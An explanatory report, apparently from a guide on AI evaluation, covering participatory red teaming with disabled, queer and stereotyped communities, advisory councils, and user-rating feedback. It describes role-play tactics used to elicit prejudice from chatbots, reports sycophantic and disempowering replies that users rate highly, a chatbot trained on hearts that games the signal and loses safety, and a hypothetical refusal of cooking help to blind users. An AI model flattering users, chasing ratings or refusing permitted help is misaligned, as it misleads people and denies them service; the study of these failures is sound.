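| A simulated user gets a dangerous reply | The system can fail this way if a person sends similar messages |
| An agent succeeds in 78 per cent of simulated conversations | The agent can handle this simulator on these tasks |
| Several different simulators rank agent A above agent B | The ranking doesn't depend on one simulator, and A deserves a trial with people |
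| People's results give the same ranking | A is better than B for similar people and tasks |
| People with the system do better than a randomly assigned group without it | The system helps similar people with this task |

The developer has to repeat at least part of the check whenever it changes the simulator, the judge or the kind of task. A new agent can also make an old check unreliable, because people may talk differently to a system that asks more questions or remembers their last visit. If a group took no part in the check, the developer still doesn't know how well the simulator represents that group, even after simulating many of its members.

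## Working with the communities an AI system affects

Developers, researchers and community organisations also work with the people an AI system affects, because red teams and simulated users may not represent them accurately. If a developer has no blind testers and asks its red team or a simulated user to pretend to be blind, the result will depend on what sighted people assume, or a language model predicts, that blind people need. Simulators also imitate speakers of some dialects worse than others.

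In a consultation, the developer asks members of a community for their views but makes the decisions itself. In joint design, the developer and the community decide together what to test and what counts as harm. In an independent community audit, the community or an organisation it trusts runs the investigation, and the developer may take no part.

| Step | Consultation | Joint design | Independent community audit |
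|---|---|---|---|
| Decide who is affected | The developer draws up the list | Either side can add a group | The community decides |
| Recruit and pay | The developer picks and pays its advisers | The developer pays, and community groups help to choose | The community recruits, and has to find the money |
| Define harm | The developer's policy applies, after comments | Both sides agree on categories, and members may have a veto | The community uses its own definition |
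| Hold sessions | Advisers respond to plans or sample replies | Members and red teamers test the system together | Members test the public product, or reason about it from outside |
| Write tests and labels | The developer's staff do it | Members help to write prompts and label replies | The community publishes findings that a developer may or may not use |
| Report back | The developer chooses what to disclose | Both sides agree in advance what to disclose | The community publishes, and asks the developer to respond |

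Consultation is the quickest to arrange. Joint design should produce better tests, because people who recognise a harm help to write them, but the developer has to give up some control. Auditors can ask questions that a company would rather avoid, such as whether it should build the system at all, but they usually can't see the training data or an unreleased model.

### Deciding who is affected

Many of the people an AI system can hurt are not its users, such as victims of AI-made intimate images or job applicants who never learn that a chatbot summarised their CVs. To find them, a developer can ask whose pictures or records the system handles, who is subject to decisions based on its output, and who does the manual work behind it. The first people the developer contacts can often name others.

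The people who label training data are easy to overlook. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where queer people (including gay, bisexual and transgender people) examined four kinds of AI system. One group considered the workers who label hateful posts so that a moderation system can learn to remove them. A queer worker in this job reads abuse about people like themselves all day. In a country that criminalises homosexuality, they can't explain why it upsets them without putting themselves at risk.

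Anthropic has run large studies of both users and the wider public. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude asked a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. In all, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude then sorted the answers. The most common worry was unreliability, which 26.7 per cent of people raised, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3 per cent.

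Everyone in that study had an account. Anthropic (2026) also had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who don't use AI. Among those who never use it, 70 per cent were worried about job losses, compared with 54 per cent of those who use it at work every day. A survey of users alone would have understated how worried the public is about job losses.

Neither study was designed to find failures. Survey respondents chose from a list of 20 possible harms, so the results could not include a harm missing from the list. The interviews were more open, but a person asked about their hopes and fears for AI may not think to mention that a chatbot became patronising when they said they were deaf. Studies like these can help a developer decide which groups to approach, but the developer then has to test the system with those groups.

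### Why a random sample misses small groups

Suppose that 2 per cent of a chatbot's users rely on screen readers, software that reads text aloud. They use the chatbot as often as everyone else, but 30 per cent of their conversations go wrong. A random sample of 500 conversations will contain about 10 of theirs, and about 3 of those will have gone wrong. There is a 5 per cent chance that the sample contains no such failure.

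Even if all three failures turn up, staff may not see what they have in common. If 3 per cent of other users' conversations go wrong, the sample will also contain about 15 unrelated failures. But if the developer collects 200 conversations from screen-reader users, about 60 will have gone wrong, enough to sort into types and fix one by one. A random sample would need about 10,000 conversations to include as many failures from screen-reader users.

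The number of useful examples also depends on the reviewers. If they recognise only a third of the group's failures, they will find one in the random sample and 20 in the targeted sample. A developer who sees only one example might conclude that nothing much is wrong.

The 200 conversations would also let the developer estimate the failure rate to within about 6 percentage points either way at 95 per cent confidence. For separate rates in five subgroups of 40 conversations each, the margin grows to about 14 points. These margins hold only if each conversation comes from a different person. Ten conversations from each of 20 people would give less precise estimates, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

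The developer should report the group's failure rate separately, or weight it by the group's share of users, so that the targeted sample doesn't distort the overall rate. In this example, the true rate across all users is 0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 3 = 3.5 per cent. Adding the 200 targeted conversations to the random 500 without weighting would give about 11 per cent.

Finding the 200 conversations can be hard. Most people don't tell a chatbot that they are disabled or gay, and a company that tried to infer it from their messages would invade their privacy and sometimes guess wrong. It is usually better to recruit people openly and ask them to use the system for things they would normally do.

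### Recruiting and paying people

The organisers of the Queer in AI workshop recruited 16 people attending a European AI conference in 2025. All had technical or policy backgrounds in AI, which helped them discuss training data but also made them unlike most queer people. Pranav and colleagues say future research should test whether people without this background find similar harms.

In *DisaBench*, Microsoft researchers Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) describe five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people recruited through a disability employee network. The participants lived in several regions and, as a group, had all the major types of disability. Recruiting through an employee network is quick, and the members already know and trust one another. But it favours people with jobs, so the workshops probably included few disabled people who can't work or can't get hired.

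*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* describes a South Korean study of 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul, whose graduates many Koreans regard as inferior. The researchers advertised on two online forums, one for professionals and one for students, and chose the participants from 117 people who expressed interest. Applicants described how the stereotype had affected them and completed a questionnaire on symptoms of trauma. The researchers excluded seven people with signs of heightened risk and gave them information about counselling.

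Screening people with a trauma questionnaire was sensible, but it is most likely to exclude those whom a stereotype has hurt most, who are also likely to know a great deal about it. A developer could offer these people safer ways to contribute, such as suggesting situations to test without reading the model's replies.

Each participant received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours ($15 to $19 an hour). They would have received the full amount even if they had stopped early, which matters because someone who loses money by leaving may stay in a session that is harming them. The researchers also argue that pay should reflect participants' emotional effort and expertise, which distinguish them from crowd workers hired to make a sample larger.

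Critics object that companies get valuable safety work from marginalised people for little or nothing. The obvious remedy is to pay these contributors what the company would pay an outside consultant. A disabled engineer on staff who attends workshops on top of their normal job is also doing unpaid work unless their manager reduces their other duties. Some people will want to contribute for free because they care about the result, but a developer shouldn't budget on that basis.

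Nobody can represent a whole community, but a developer can recruit through several routes, publish who took part, and avoid making claims about people who did not. The head of a charity may know about hundreds of members' experiences but have little recent experience of their own, so it helps to include both leaders and ordinary members.

### Agreeing on what counts as harm

Kim and colleagues began by looking for failures instead of starting from an existing list of harms. Red teamers and disabled people tested several models, and the workshop participants described problems from their own use. These were then sorted into categories over five working sessions. A category stayed only if the team had seen the harm in a model's output and the people it affected considered it meaningful, which in effect gave disabled contributors a veto over any category.

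The final list has twelve categories, some of which general lists of AI harms had omitted or covered only in broad terms. One is pity, where a model treats a disabled person as tragic or heroic. Another is giving worse answers once a user mentions a disability. "Digital strain" covers very long or badly organised replies that overload people who have difficulty processing text. "Behaviour reinforcement" means strengthening a harmful pattern, for instance by giving a person who is afraid to leave home a list of everything that could go wrong outside.

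A person who asks for such a list may well be satisfied with the reply, which is accurate and does what they asked. A reviewer who knew nothing about agoraphobia would probably pass it. Disabled contributors also pointed out that some harms affect even users who know not to trust the model. Someone with dyslexia, for example, has to struggle through an overlong reply before they can decide to ignore it.

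The veto gave disabled people real power to remove categories, but they could not force the team to keep a harm that it had not seen in a model's output, even if they had experienced that harm at home. A fairer rule would keep such a harm on a provisional list until somebody had searched for it properly. A veto can also silence a minority within the community if most people present don't recognise that minority's problem.

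Advisers have less power in a consultation. In October 2025, OpenAI created a council of researchers in fields such as psychology, child development and human-computer interaction. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council advises the company, asks questions and helps define healthy interactions with AI, while OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions.

The council's influence became clearer when it disagreed with OpenAI over a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company briefed the council in January 2026 and that the members unanimously objected. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get round the age checks.

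OpenAI later put the project on hold indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Employees and investors had also objected by then, and the company's age-checking system was mistaking about 12 per cent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so about 12 million of them could have gained access. The council may have contributed to the decision, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

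Critics of token consultation worry that a company will recruit respected advisers, ignore them and still benefit from their reputations. Advisers can protect themselves by getting the company to agree, before they join, to answer their formal objections in writing and let them publish both. They should also insist on seeing plans while they are still easy to change. Pranav and colleagues note that companies typically consult affected communities only after they have chosen a system's purpose and data and put it into use.

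### What lived experience adds to red teaming

In participatory red teaming, members of an affected community search for failures and help decide what counts as a failure. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* is one of the few studies to measure how this affects participants. After a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red teaming, each of the 20 participants spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, to produce prejudice against graduates like themselves. They could use prompt templates. For each attempt, they saved the conversation, marked the decisive passage, rated how harmful it was and explained why.

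The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. They drew on their own experiences and those of people they knew. One man, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive district hired only graduates of prestigious universities. He had the model play one of these parents gossiping about a tutor after an interview. Others noticed when a reply made them uneasy in a familiar way, and used that feeling to choose their next question.

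Many participants objected to replies that contained no insult but treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it by working harder. An outsider might have read these replies as encouragement. Participants also complained that the models expressed prejudice in many ways but disagreed with it in only a few stock ways. The researchers suggest collecting good replies as well as bad ones, so that developers can teach models a wider range of responses.

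The 63 per cent success rate doesn't measure how prejudiced the chatbots were, because participants judged their own attacks and their most common tactic was to tell the model to play a prejudiced person. In some of the ambiguous cases, the participant had asked for the stereotype too directly. The study also had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show that insiders find more failures or different ones. Participants believed that insiders do, and the tutor's example makes this plausible. A proper test would give insiders and outsiders the same models, time and training, and have a mixed panel judge the results without knowing who produced them.

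### What it costs the participants

The researchers gave participants psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The average increase in distress was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which psychologists count as a large effect. Negative emotions increased almost as much by the same measure. Participants became more conscious of the stigma against them, and their view of their group worsened, particularly their sense of how much others valued it. Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly.

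Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the model's insults instead of questioning them. Several took the replies as society's honest opinion, because the model had learned from so many people's writing. One man's attacks all failed, but he still felt ashamed because he had repeatedly had to present himself as inferior to set them up.

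Most participants nevertheless valued the experience and wanted to do it again, and fourteen thought 45 minutes was too short. Participants were proud of finding faults, felt that they were protecting people like themselves, and said they would trust AI less readily in future. However, they were volunteers interviewed straight after the session, and the questionnaires found negative effects and no increase in positive emotion. A company should take these accounts seriously, but shouldn't treat them as proof that the work is good for people.

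The researchers did not test the participants again, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted. They also had no control group, so they can't say how much of the distress came from reading abuse about themselves rather than from reading abuse at all. Someone who did this work every day would face a greater risk than someone who did it for 45 minutes.

Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress during the session and could stop it. Afterwards, participants took a break with a breathing exercise, discussed what they had seen, and received contact details for free counselling. The researchers recommend teaching people beforehand that a model's confident statements may have no basis in fact, and counting a good reply from the model as a successful result. Some participants already found it comforting when the model refused to insult them.

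A developer can also reduce community members' exposure to abuse. Members could supply the situations to test, a program could produce and run hundreds of variations, and members could then judge a small selection of the replies in short sessions. They would read less abuse and wouldn't have to write any. But they would also lose the chance to follow up a suspicious reply, where their experience seemed most useful, so it makes sense to keep offering live sessions to those who want them.

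### Auditing without the developer

Pranav and colleagues describe a 90-minute workshop in which four groups spent 30 minutes analysing hypothetical cases: a mental health chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that shows personalised adverts, a system that removes sexual images from social media, and the labelling work behind such systems. Participants used a scheme first developed for risks to children online. It covers content (what a system produces or removes), conduct (the behaviour it encourages), contact (the relationships it creates or cuts off) and contract (the terms on which people use it or work for it).

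All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. A tester might find that the image-removal system deletes too many photographs of drag performers, but the group that examined it asked who had decided what "sexually explicit" meant and whose standards they had applied. If the definition is at fault, training the model to follow it more accurately won't help.

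The group that examined the advertising chatbot worried that it would exploit what people told it in confidence. A person who admitted to a gambling problem might see adverts for casinos, and someone who had just come out might see one for conversion therapy. The group on mental health chatbots feared that a model trained on therapists' transcripts would learn prejudices that had driven queer people away from therapy. But its members accepted that a flawed chatbot may still be better than nothing for a teenager who can't safely talk to anyone nearby.

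The participants did not test a particular product, so their findings are hypotheses about faults a product might have. A developer could test many of them. For example, it could write conversations in which users mention coming out and check which adverts follow. The agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because every group filled in a worksheet that asked about the same stages of development. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they can't show that their method finds harms that an ordinary audit would miss.

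Outsiders can test a product once it is public. In *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, Bonifacic (October 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had tested the product extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. Such a group can publish a verdict that an adviser to OpenAI might have to keep private. But the product is already in use by then, so teenagers may have encountered the same failures before the testers did.

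### Turning findings into prompts and labels

After the workshops, Kim and colleagues wrote 175 test prompts. Each combined one of 12 categories of harm, one of five areas of disability, one of seven parts of life (such as work or healthcare), and either an ordinary question or an attack. There are 840 such combinations, so the test covers at most about a fifth of them. Red teamers and disability specialists on the team wrote most of the prompts by hand to reflect how a disabled person would really ask.

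The ordinary questions are the most useful part because they reveal harms that a red team would miss if it only tried to provoke insults. For example, when a blind person asks how to fry an egg, a model may tell them to touch the hot pan to check whether the egg is done. Of the replies to ordinary questions, 13.9 per cent were harmful.

The team ran the prompts on three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, which gave 525 replies. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Four people with experience of disability labelled the replies, and two of them independently judged each reply without knowing which model had written it. They disagreed on 143 replies, or 27.2 per cent, and a fifth person decided those.

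Agreement was much higher for some harms than others. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.31 but was only 0.09 for pity. Kim and colleagues argue that the instructions were clear enough, since they produced good agreement on physical danger and stereotypes, and that disabled people really disagree about pity. Labellers also gave their highest harm ratings to prompts in the categories closest to their own disability.

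This disagreement greatly affects the results. If a reply counts as harmful only when both labellers said so, 67 of the 525 replies (13 per cent) were harmful. If one objection is enough, the figure is 40 per cent. Using the fifth person's decisions, it is 23.6 per cent. A developer should publish all three figures and keep the individual labels, because a single figure hides disagreement within the community. The choice of figure matters less for comparing models, since Phi-4 did best and Llama 4 Maverick worst both among the undisputed replies and after the fifth person's decisions.

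A developer can use a community's judgement even when its members disagree, because it can treat different cases differently. Nobody defends telling a blind person to touch a hot pan, so the model should never do it. People differ about whether to say "disabled person" or "person with a disability", so the model can follow the user's choice. Acceptable wording also varies between languages. The French government officially uses the word "handicapped", which many English speakers find offensive, so Kim and colleagues warn against simply translating the test and recommend working with disabled people in each language.

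Two automated checks missed almost all of the replies that people had labelled harmful. A moderation tool from OpenAI flagged 1 per cent of them, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2 per cent. Their makers designed them to catch overt abuse, so they were unlikely to detect bad cooking advice. An AI judge with the twelve definitions in its instructions might do better, and a developer could test it against the human labels.

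More than 100 people influenced the categories, but far fewer wrote the prompts and labels, and the authors were among the labellers. No team member had direct experience of being deaf or hard of hearing, so the team relied on workshop participants and published research. The authors work for a company that sells AI, and they say this could have led them to prioritise harms that the company can easily fix. Other disabled people could check for both problems by relabelling a sample of the replies.

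### When professionals can speak for the people they treat

OpenAI relies heavily on professionals, including mental health clinicians and researchers from its Global Physician Network, who help shape the model's behaviour and test ChatGPT's replies. The company consulted this network and its well-being council on a feature for naming a trusted contact, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In August 2026 it announced a partnership on young people's mental health with the leading professional body for psychologists in the United States, in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026).

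Clinicians are the right people to judge whether a dose is dangerous or a reply misses the signs of a stroke. Patients usually can't tell, and a wrong answer can kill them. Clinicians have also seen many patients, so they can recognise an uncommon problem that any one patient would meet only once. They can help when the people concerned can't safely take part, such as when someone is currently suicidal. They can also help when those people may not recognise the harm, such as when a chatbot keeps praising the plans of someone in a manic episode.

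Professionals outside medicine can notice such things too. In Anthropic's interviews, teachers were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as other people to report having seen someone's ability to think decline, presumably among their students. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay may not notice the decline. Teachers could be wrong about the cause, but their reports are a good reason to investigate.

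Clinicians know less about what happens outside the consulting room. They don't see people who avoid doctors, and their patients may hide things from them that they tell a chatbot. They also can't feel what it is like to get another generic reply after years of treatment. A profession may also have harmed the group it now speaks for. Doctors long classified homosexuality as an illness, and Pranav and colleagues point out that traces of this remain in the clinical literature. A panel of therapists could therefore approve replies that queer patients would find insulting.

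*DisaBench* has the most direct evidence on whether experts can stand in for members of an affected community. A fifth person, an experienced red teamer without a disability, settled the disputed labels. Kim and colleagues found that this person flagged fewer of the subtle harms than labellers whose own experience matched the category. However, this was only one person, who judged only cases on which others had already disagreed, and a disability nurse might have done better. Ren and colleagues reported another reason for caution, which is that psychologists' questionnaires confused users of a Chinese therapy chatbot.

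A developer could measure how much clinicians and patients differ in judging its product by asking both groups to label the same few hundred replies independently. If they agree about physical danger but not about whether a reply is dismissive, the developer can rely on clinicians to judge danger but has to keep asking patients which replies are dismissive. When patients are too ill to take part, people who have recovered from the same condition can often represent them better than a professional can. Older teenagers can speak for themselves with suitable consent and support, but parents and child psychologists will have to speak for small children.

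### Reporting back what changed

OpenAI has given one fairly specific account of how it used advice. When it introduced parental controls, it asked individual council members which controls to build first and how to tell parents that their child might be in distress. OpenAI says their answers influenced the tone of the messages, which it wanted both parents and teenagers to find caring and respectful. Only teenagers can say whether they find the messages caring and respectful.

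Anthropic says that its interviews help shape how it builds Claude, but its description of the interview tool gives no example of a change. The 80,508 people who took part cannot tell from the published results whether their answers affected the model. With so many interviews, it would be difficult to trace a change to a single answer, and perhaps no single answer led to one. But the company could at least say which common complaints led to a new test or a different instruction to the model.

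A useful report lists each finding, what the developer did about it and, if it did nothing, why. Participants should receive it before the public does, in a form they can use, which for some will mean large print, sign language or plain language. The developer should send it even if the news is disappointing, because people who hear nothing are unlikely to help again and may advise others not to.

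Developers should also pay participants to test the repaired model. A developer could stop a model from telling blind people to touch a hot pan by making it refuse to discuss cooking with them. The model would score better on tests for physical harm, but blind users could no longer get recipes from it.

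## User ratings, complaints and reports from outside

Developers can work closely with only a few hundred members of a community, but once a system is public, anyone can report a fault. Users press a thumbs-down button or write to customer support. Researchers, journalists and lawyers also report faults, sometimes on behalf of people who have never used the system.

| Channel | What the developer receives | Usual path to a fix |
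|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | One click and the conversation it refers to | Staff compare ratings between versions, read a sample, or use them in training |
| Comment form | A category and perhaps a sentence or two | Staff or a language model sort the comments, and engineers see the common themes |
| Support complaint | A problem described by someone who wants an answer | A support agent solves it or passes it to engineers |
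| Bug bounty | A repeatable attack from someone who hopes to be paid | Security staff reproduce the attack, pay the finder and fix the weakness |
| Researcher's flaw report | Evidence of a type of failure, often with a planned publication date | Staff try to fix it before the researcher publishes |
| Incident database | Public summaries of harm, often based on news stories | Staff look for entries about their own or similar products |
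| Journalism | Questions before publication and public pressure afterwards | Managers order an investigation |
| Lawsuit | Detailed allegations and demands for internal records | The company settles, obeys a court order, or changes the product to avoid more claims |

Ratings take the least effort to give, and developers can feed them straight into training. They are also easy to misread.

### What the feedback form lets people say

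In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) examined ChatGPT's feedback buttons as they worked in May 2023. After pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a user could write a comment and tick boxes based on whether the reply was helpful, honest and harmless. A user who asked for a new reply could say whether it was better than the old one, worse or the same. A year later, OpenAI had replaced the empty text box with a list of complaints to choose from, and sometimes asked users to pick the better of two replies.

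This kind of form works well for reporting a wrong date or broken code. It is much less useful for a problem that develops over weeks, because each rating applies to a single reply. Users could not change a rating later if the advice turned out badly, or discuss a problem with other users and report it as a group. Only people who used ChatGPT could comment on it, which excluded someone whose ex-partner had used a chatbot to write them threatening messages.

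Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, recruited through social media, online forums and a paid survey site. Of these, 76 per cent had used the thumbs buttons but only 29 per cent had written a comment. Both figures are probably far too high for users in general, since the researchers sought people who had given feedback. Among 78 people who had never used any of the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing the features existed.

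The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to help develop the AI, describe how it handled their own kind of task, or report a technical fault. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives, even though OpenAI had asked for feedback on harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT. Only 11 per cent had heard back from the company, and most of those were satisfied with the response.

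The respondents were mostly young, male and European early adopters of ChatGPT, so their answers don't describe its users today. But this basic form of feedback is still in use. Claude.ai has thumbs buttons, and pressing one shares the full text of the conversation with Anthropic, as the company explains in its account of a 2026 study. Staff can therefore look for the cause of a complaint even if the user gives no reason. But sharing the full text also gives people a reason not to rate their most private conversations, which may include some of the most serious failures.

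### How many conversations get a rating

Few companies publish how often users rate their AI's responses. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) measured this for a coding assistant that Google provides to its own programmers. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, 372 regular users had about 6,300 conversations, with some 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns (0.6 per cent) in 120 conversations (2 per cent). Nam and colleagues think people don't want to interrupt their work to give ratings. The programmers expressed annoyance or pleasure in their next message about 13 times as often as they rated a turn, so developers can also look for failures in unrated conversations.

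The rate at Meta was lower still. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and add a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages received one. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a heart can only express approval and adding one takes more effort than a click.

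Even when users rate few messages, a large company gets plenty of ratings. If a chatbot sends a billion messages a day and users rate one in a thousand, the company receives a million ratings a day. Collecting more would help little if the people who rate, or the conversations they choose to rate, are unrepresentative.

### How raters differ from other users

Users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts mainly for companionship, recommendations and help with personal writing, and often used them to end a conversation warmly. Developers can therefore learn a lot from hearts about how friendly the chatbot is, but very little about how well it does arithmetic.

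Satisfied and dissatisfied users may also differ in how often they leave ratings. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a deployed system whose ratings implied that 34 per cent of replies were satisfactory, while a corrected estimate was 83 per cent. Such a gap could arise if dissatisfied users left ratings much more often than satisfied ones. The corrected estimate came from an earlier publication of their own method, however, so it doesn't independently confirm that the method works.

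Let *q* be the true share of satisfactory replies, *a* the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and *b* the chance that a dissatisfied user does. If satisfied users always choose thumbs-up and dissatisfied users thumbs-down, then

share of ratings that are thumbs-up = *qa* ÷ (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

When *q* is 0.83, the ratings will show 34 per cent approval if dissatisfied users are about 9.5 times as likely to rate.

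The bias could just as well go the other way, with satisfied users more likely to rate. Of some 60,000 ChatGPT replies that users rated between June 2024 and June 2025 and then followed with another message, 86 per cent got a thumbs-up. That would happen if 86 per cent of the replies were satisfactory and everyone was equally likely to rate them, or if only 60 per cent were satisfactory and satisfied users were four times as likely to rate. A developer can't tell from the ratings alone which is true.

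Morandi and Viswanathan try to correct for this by sorting conversations into topics, estimating the quality of replies on each topic, and weighting each estimate by the topic's share of all conversations rather than its share of ratings. If coding questions make up 10 per cent of conversations but 40 per cent of ratings, they get 10 per cent of the weight. This doesn't help if unhappy users rate more often than happy ones within every topic, so the method also requires a rough advance estimate of how often thumbs-up ratings arrive and how heavily thumbs-down ratings outnumber them.

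The researchers tested the method on a public collection of AI replies, using simulated users with biased ratings and treating GPT-4's scores as correct. The raw ratings were off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13. Versions of the method without the advance information were still off by 22 to 33 points. However, the researchers designed the bias that the method corrected, and real users may behave differently.

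A simpler check is to ask users in randomly chosen conversations for a rating and compare their ratings with unprompted ones. Some people will ignore the request, but it will reach many who would never have looked for the rating button.

### Harmful answers that users like

User ratings would not reveal harms that users enjoy, even if every user gave ratings. OpenAI discovered this with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. A study of Claude has since measured how people rate several kinds of potentially harmful conversation.

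In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that they could lead someone to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that isn't really their own, or act against their values. For example, a user might describe an argument and ask whether their partner is abusive, and Claude might say yes after hearing only one side. Or a user might ask Claude what to text a date, send its words unchanged, and do this a hundred times.

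Researchers used an AI judge to assess about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, and checked its labels against human labels. The judge found severe potential for false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted moral judgements in one in 2,100, and for actions against the user's values in one in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70 for each type. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

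The researchers then applied the same labels to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This held for all three types and was consistent across subjects.

The results changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Conversations had a lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average when users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then written that they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory, and seemed to have acted on it still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, because people who think a chatbot has shown them the truth have no reason to complain about it.

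These results have several weaknesses. The researchers could detect regret only when users mentioned it in the same conversation, and users who do that are likely to give a bad rating. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. Some people may have been right to like a direct answer, because a reply that could cause harm doesn't always do so. Anthropic warns that people who rate may not be typical users, and that their ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences.

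Changes over time are especially hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the study, most sharply around June 2025. Claude may have become worse, or people may have become more willing to confide in it. Claude may also have been making fewer simple mistakes. Users would then have complained less about those, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the rated ones.

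Experiments can separate the effect of a reply from the effect of who asks for it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, then read a randomly assigned AI reply, either a sycophantic one that took their side or one that did not.

People rated the sycophantic reply 0.63 points higher for quality and said they were more likely to use the AI again, by 0.82 points. They were also 2.08 points more convinced that they were in the right and 1.34 points less willing to repair the relationship. For the first conflict, that lowered willingness from about 5.1 to 3.8. In the other experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI, and the effects were in the same direction.

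The random assignment makes this good evidence that sycophancy caused the differences. Participants reported only what they intended to do, so the study doesn't show how many friendships ended as a result. But the replies that had a worse effect on those intentions received better ratings, so a developer who ranked the two kinds of reply by user rating would have chosen the more harmful kind.

### What happens when a developer trains on ratings

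Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, using a million examples from Meta AI. They counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most users never give hearts. The model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering the unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped.

The researchers then used these predictions, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, to train two new versions of a chatbot. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent when the predictions had a small weight and by 28 per cent when they had a larger one. The chatbot also became more bubbly, and when hearts counted for too much, it learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Both versions scored worse on safety than a version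 trained without hearts, and the one that earned more hearts also lost more helpfulness.

Meta had a reason to choose hearts, since among new users a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. But return visits don't prove that a chatbot is good for people, and Han and colleagues warn against using the predictions without separate checks on safety and accuracy.

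Training on people's preferences doesn't always have such a clear effect. A preference model scores replies during training, and Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. It didn't show the strong preference for disempowering replies that raw thumbs ratings suggest, but it didn't make them less common either.

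### Why common faults can produce few reports

Faults that users would dislike can also go unreported if users don't notice them. Suppose that a chatbot stops halfway through a reply in 1,000 conversations a month, and wrongly says that two medicines are safe to take together in 1,000. Users notice 80 per cent of the unfinished replies but only 5 per cent of the wrong answers about medicines. If they report 5 per cent of the faults they notice, the developer receives 40 reports a month about unfinished replies and two or three about medicines.

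The developer receives 1,000 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 40 reports of unfinished replies and, on average, 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 reports about medicines. Anyone who judged by the number of reports would think that unfinished replies were 16 times as common. In about one month in twelve, nobody would report the medicine fault. If staff investigated only faults with at least ten reports in a month, they would have less than a one in 3,000 chance of investigating the medicine fault in any given month.

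Helping users notice errors about medicines would do more good than a bigger feedback button. If a bigger button led users to report 10 per cent of what they noticed instead of 5, the developer would receive 80 reports of unfinished replies and 5 about medicines, and the ratio would still be 16 to 1. If the chatbot instead linked to an official list of drug interactions and 40 per cent of users then spotted the mistake, the developer would receive 20 reports about medicines.

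The developer could also correct the complaint counts by dividing each one by the share of cases that lead to a complaint. Dividing 40 by 0.04 (0.80 × 0.05) and 2.5 by 0.0025 (0.05 × 0.05) gives 1,000 cases of each fault. In practice the developer won't know these shares, but it can estimate them by finding examples of a fault in some other way and checking how many of the affected users complained. For the medicine fault, it would need about 4,000 examples to expect ten complaints.

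Most developers will have few examples of a fault they have just heard about, so they should consider severity before counting reports. Two credible reports of dangerous advice about medicines are reason enough to search for more cases, even if 40 people are complaining about something else.

### Bug bounties and flaw reports

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find a weakness and report it privately. The method comes from computer security, where a finder can usually demonstrate a specific flaw and the company can fix it. When OpenAI started a bounty programme in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and harmful replies because it did not regard them as bugs that engineers could fix one at a time.

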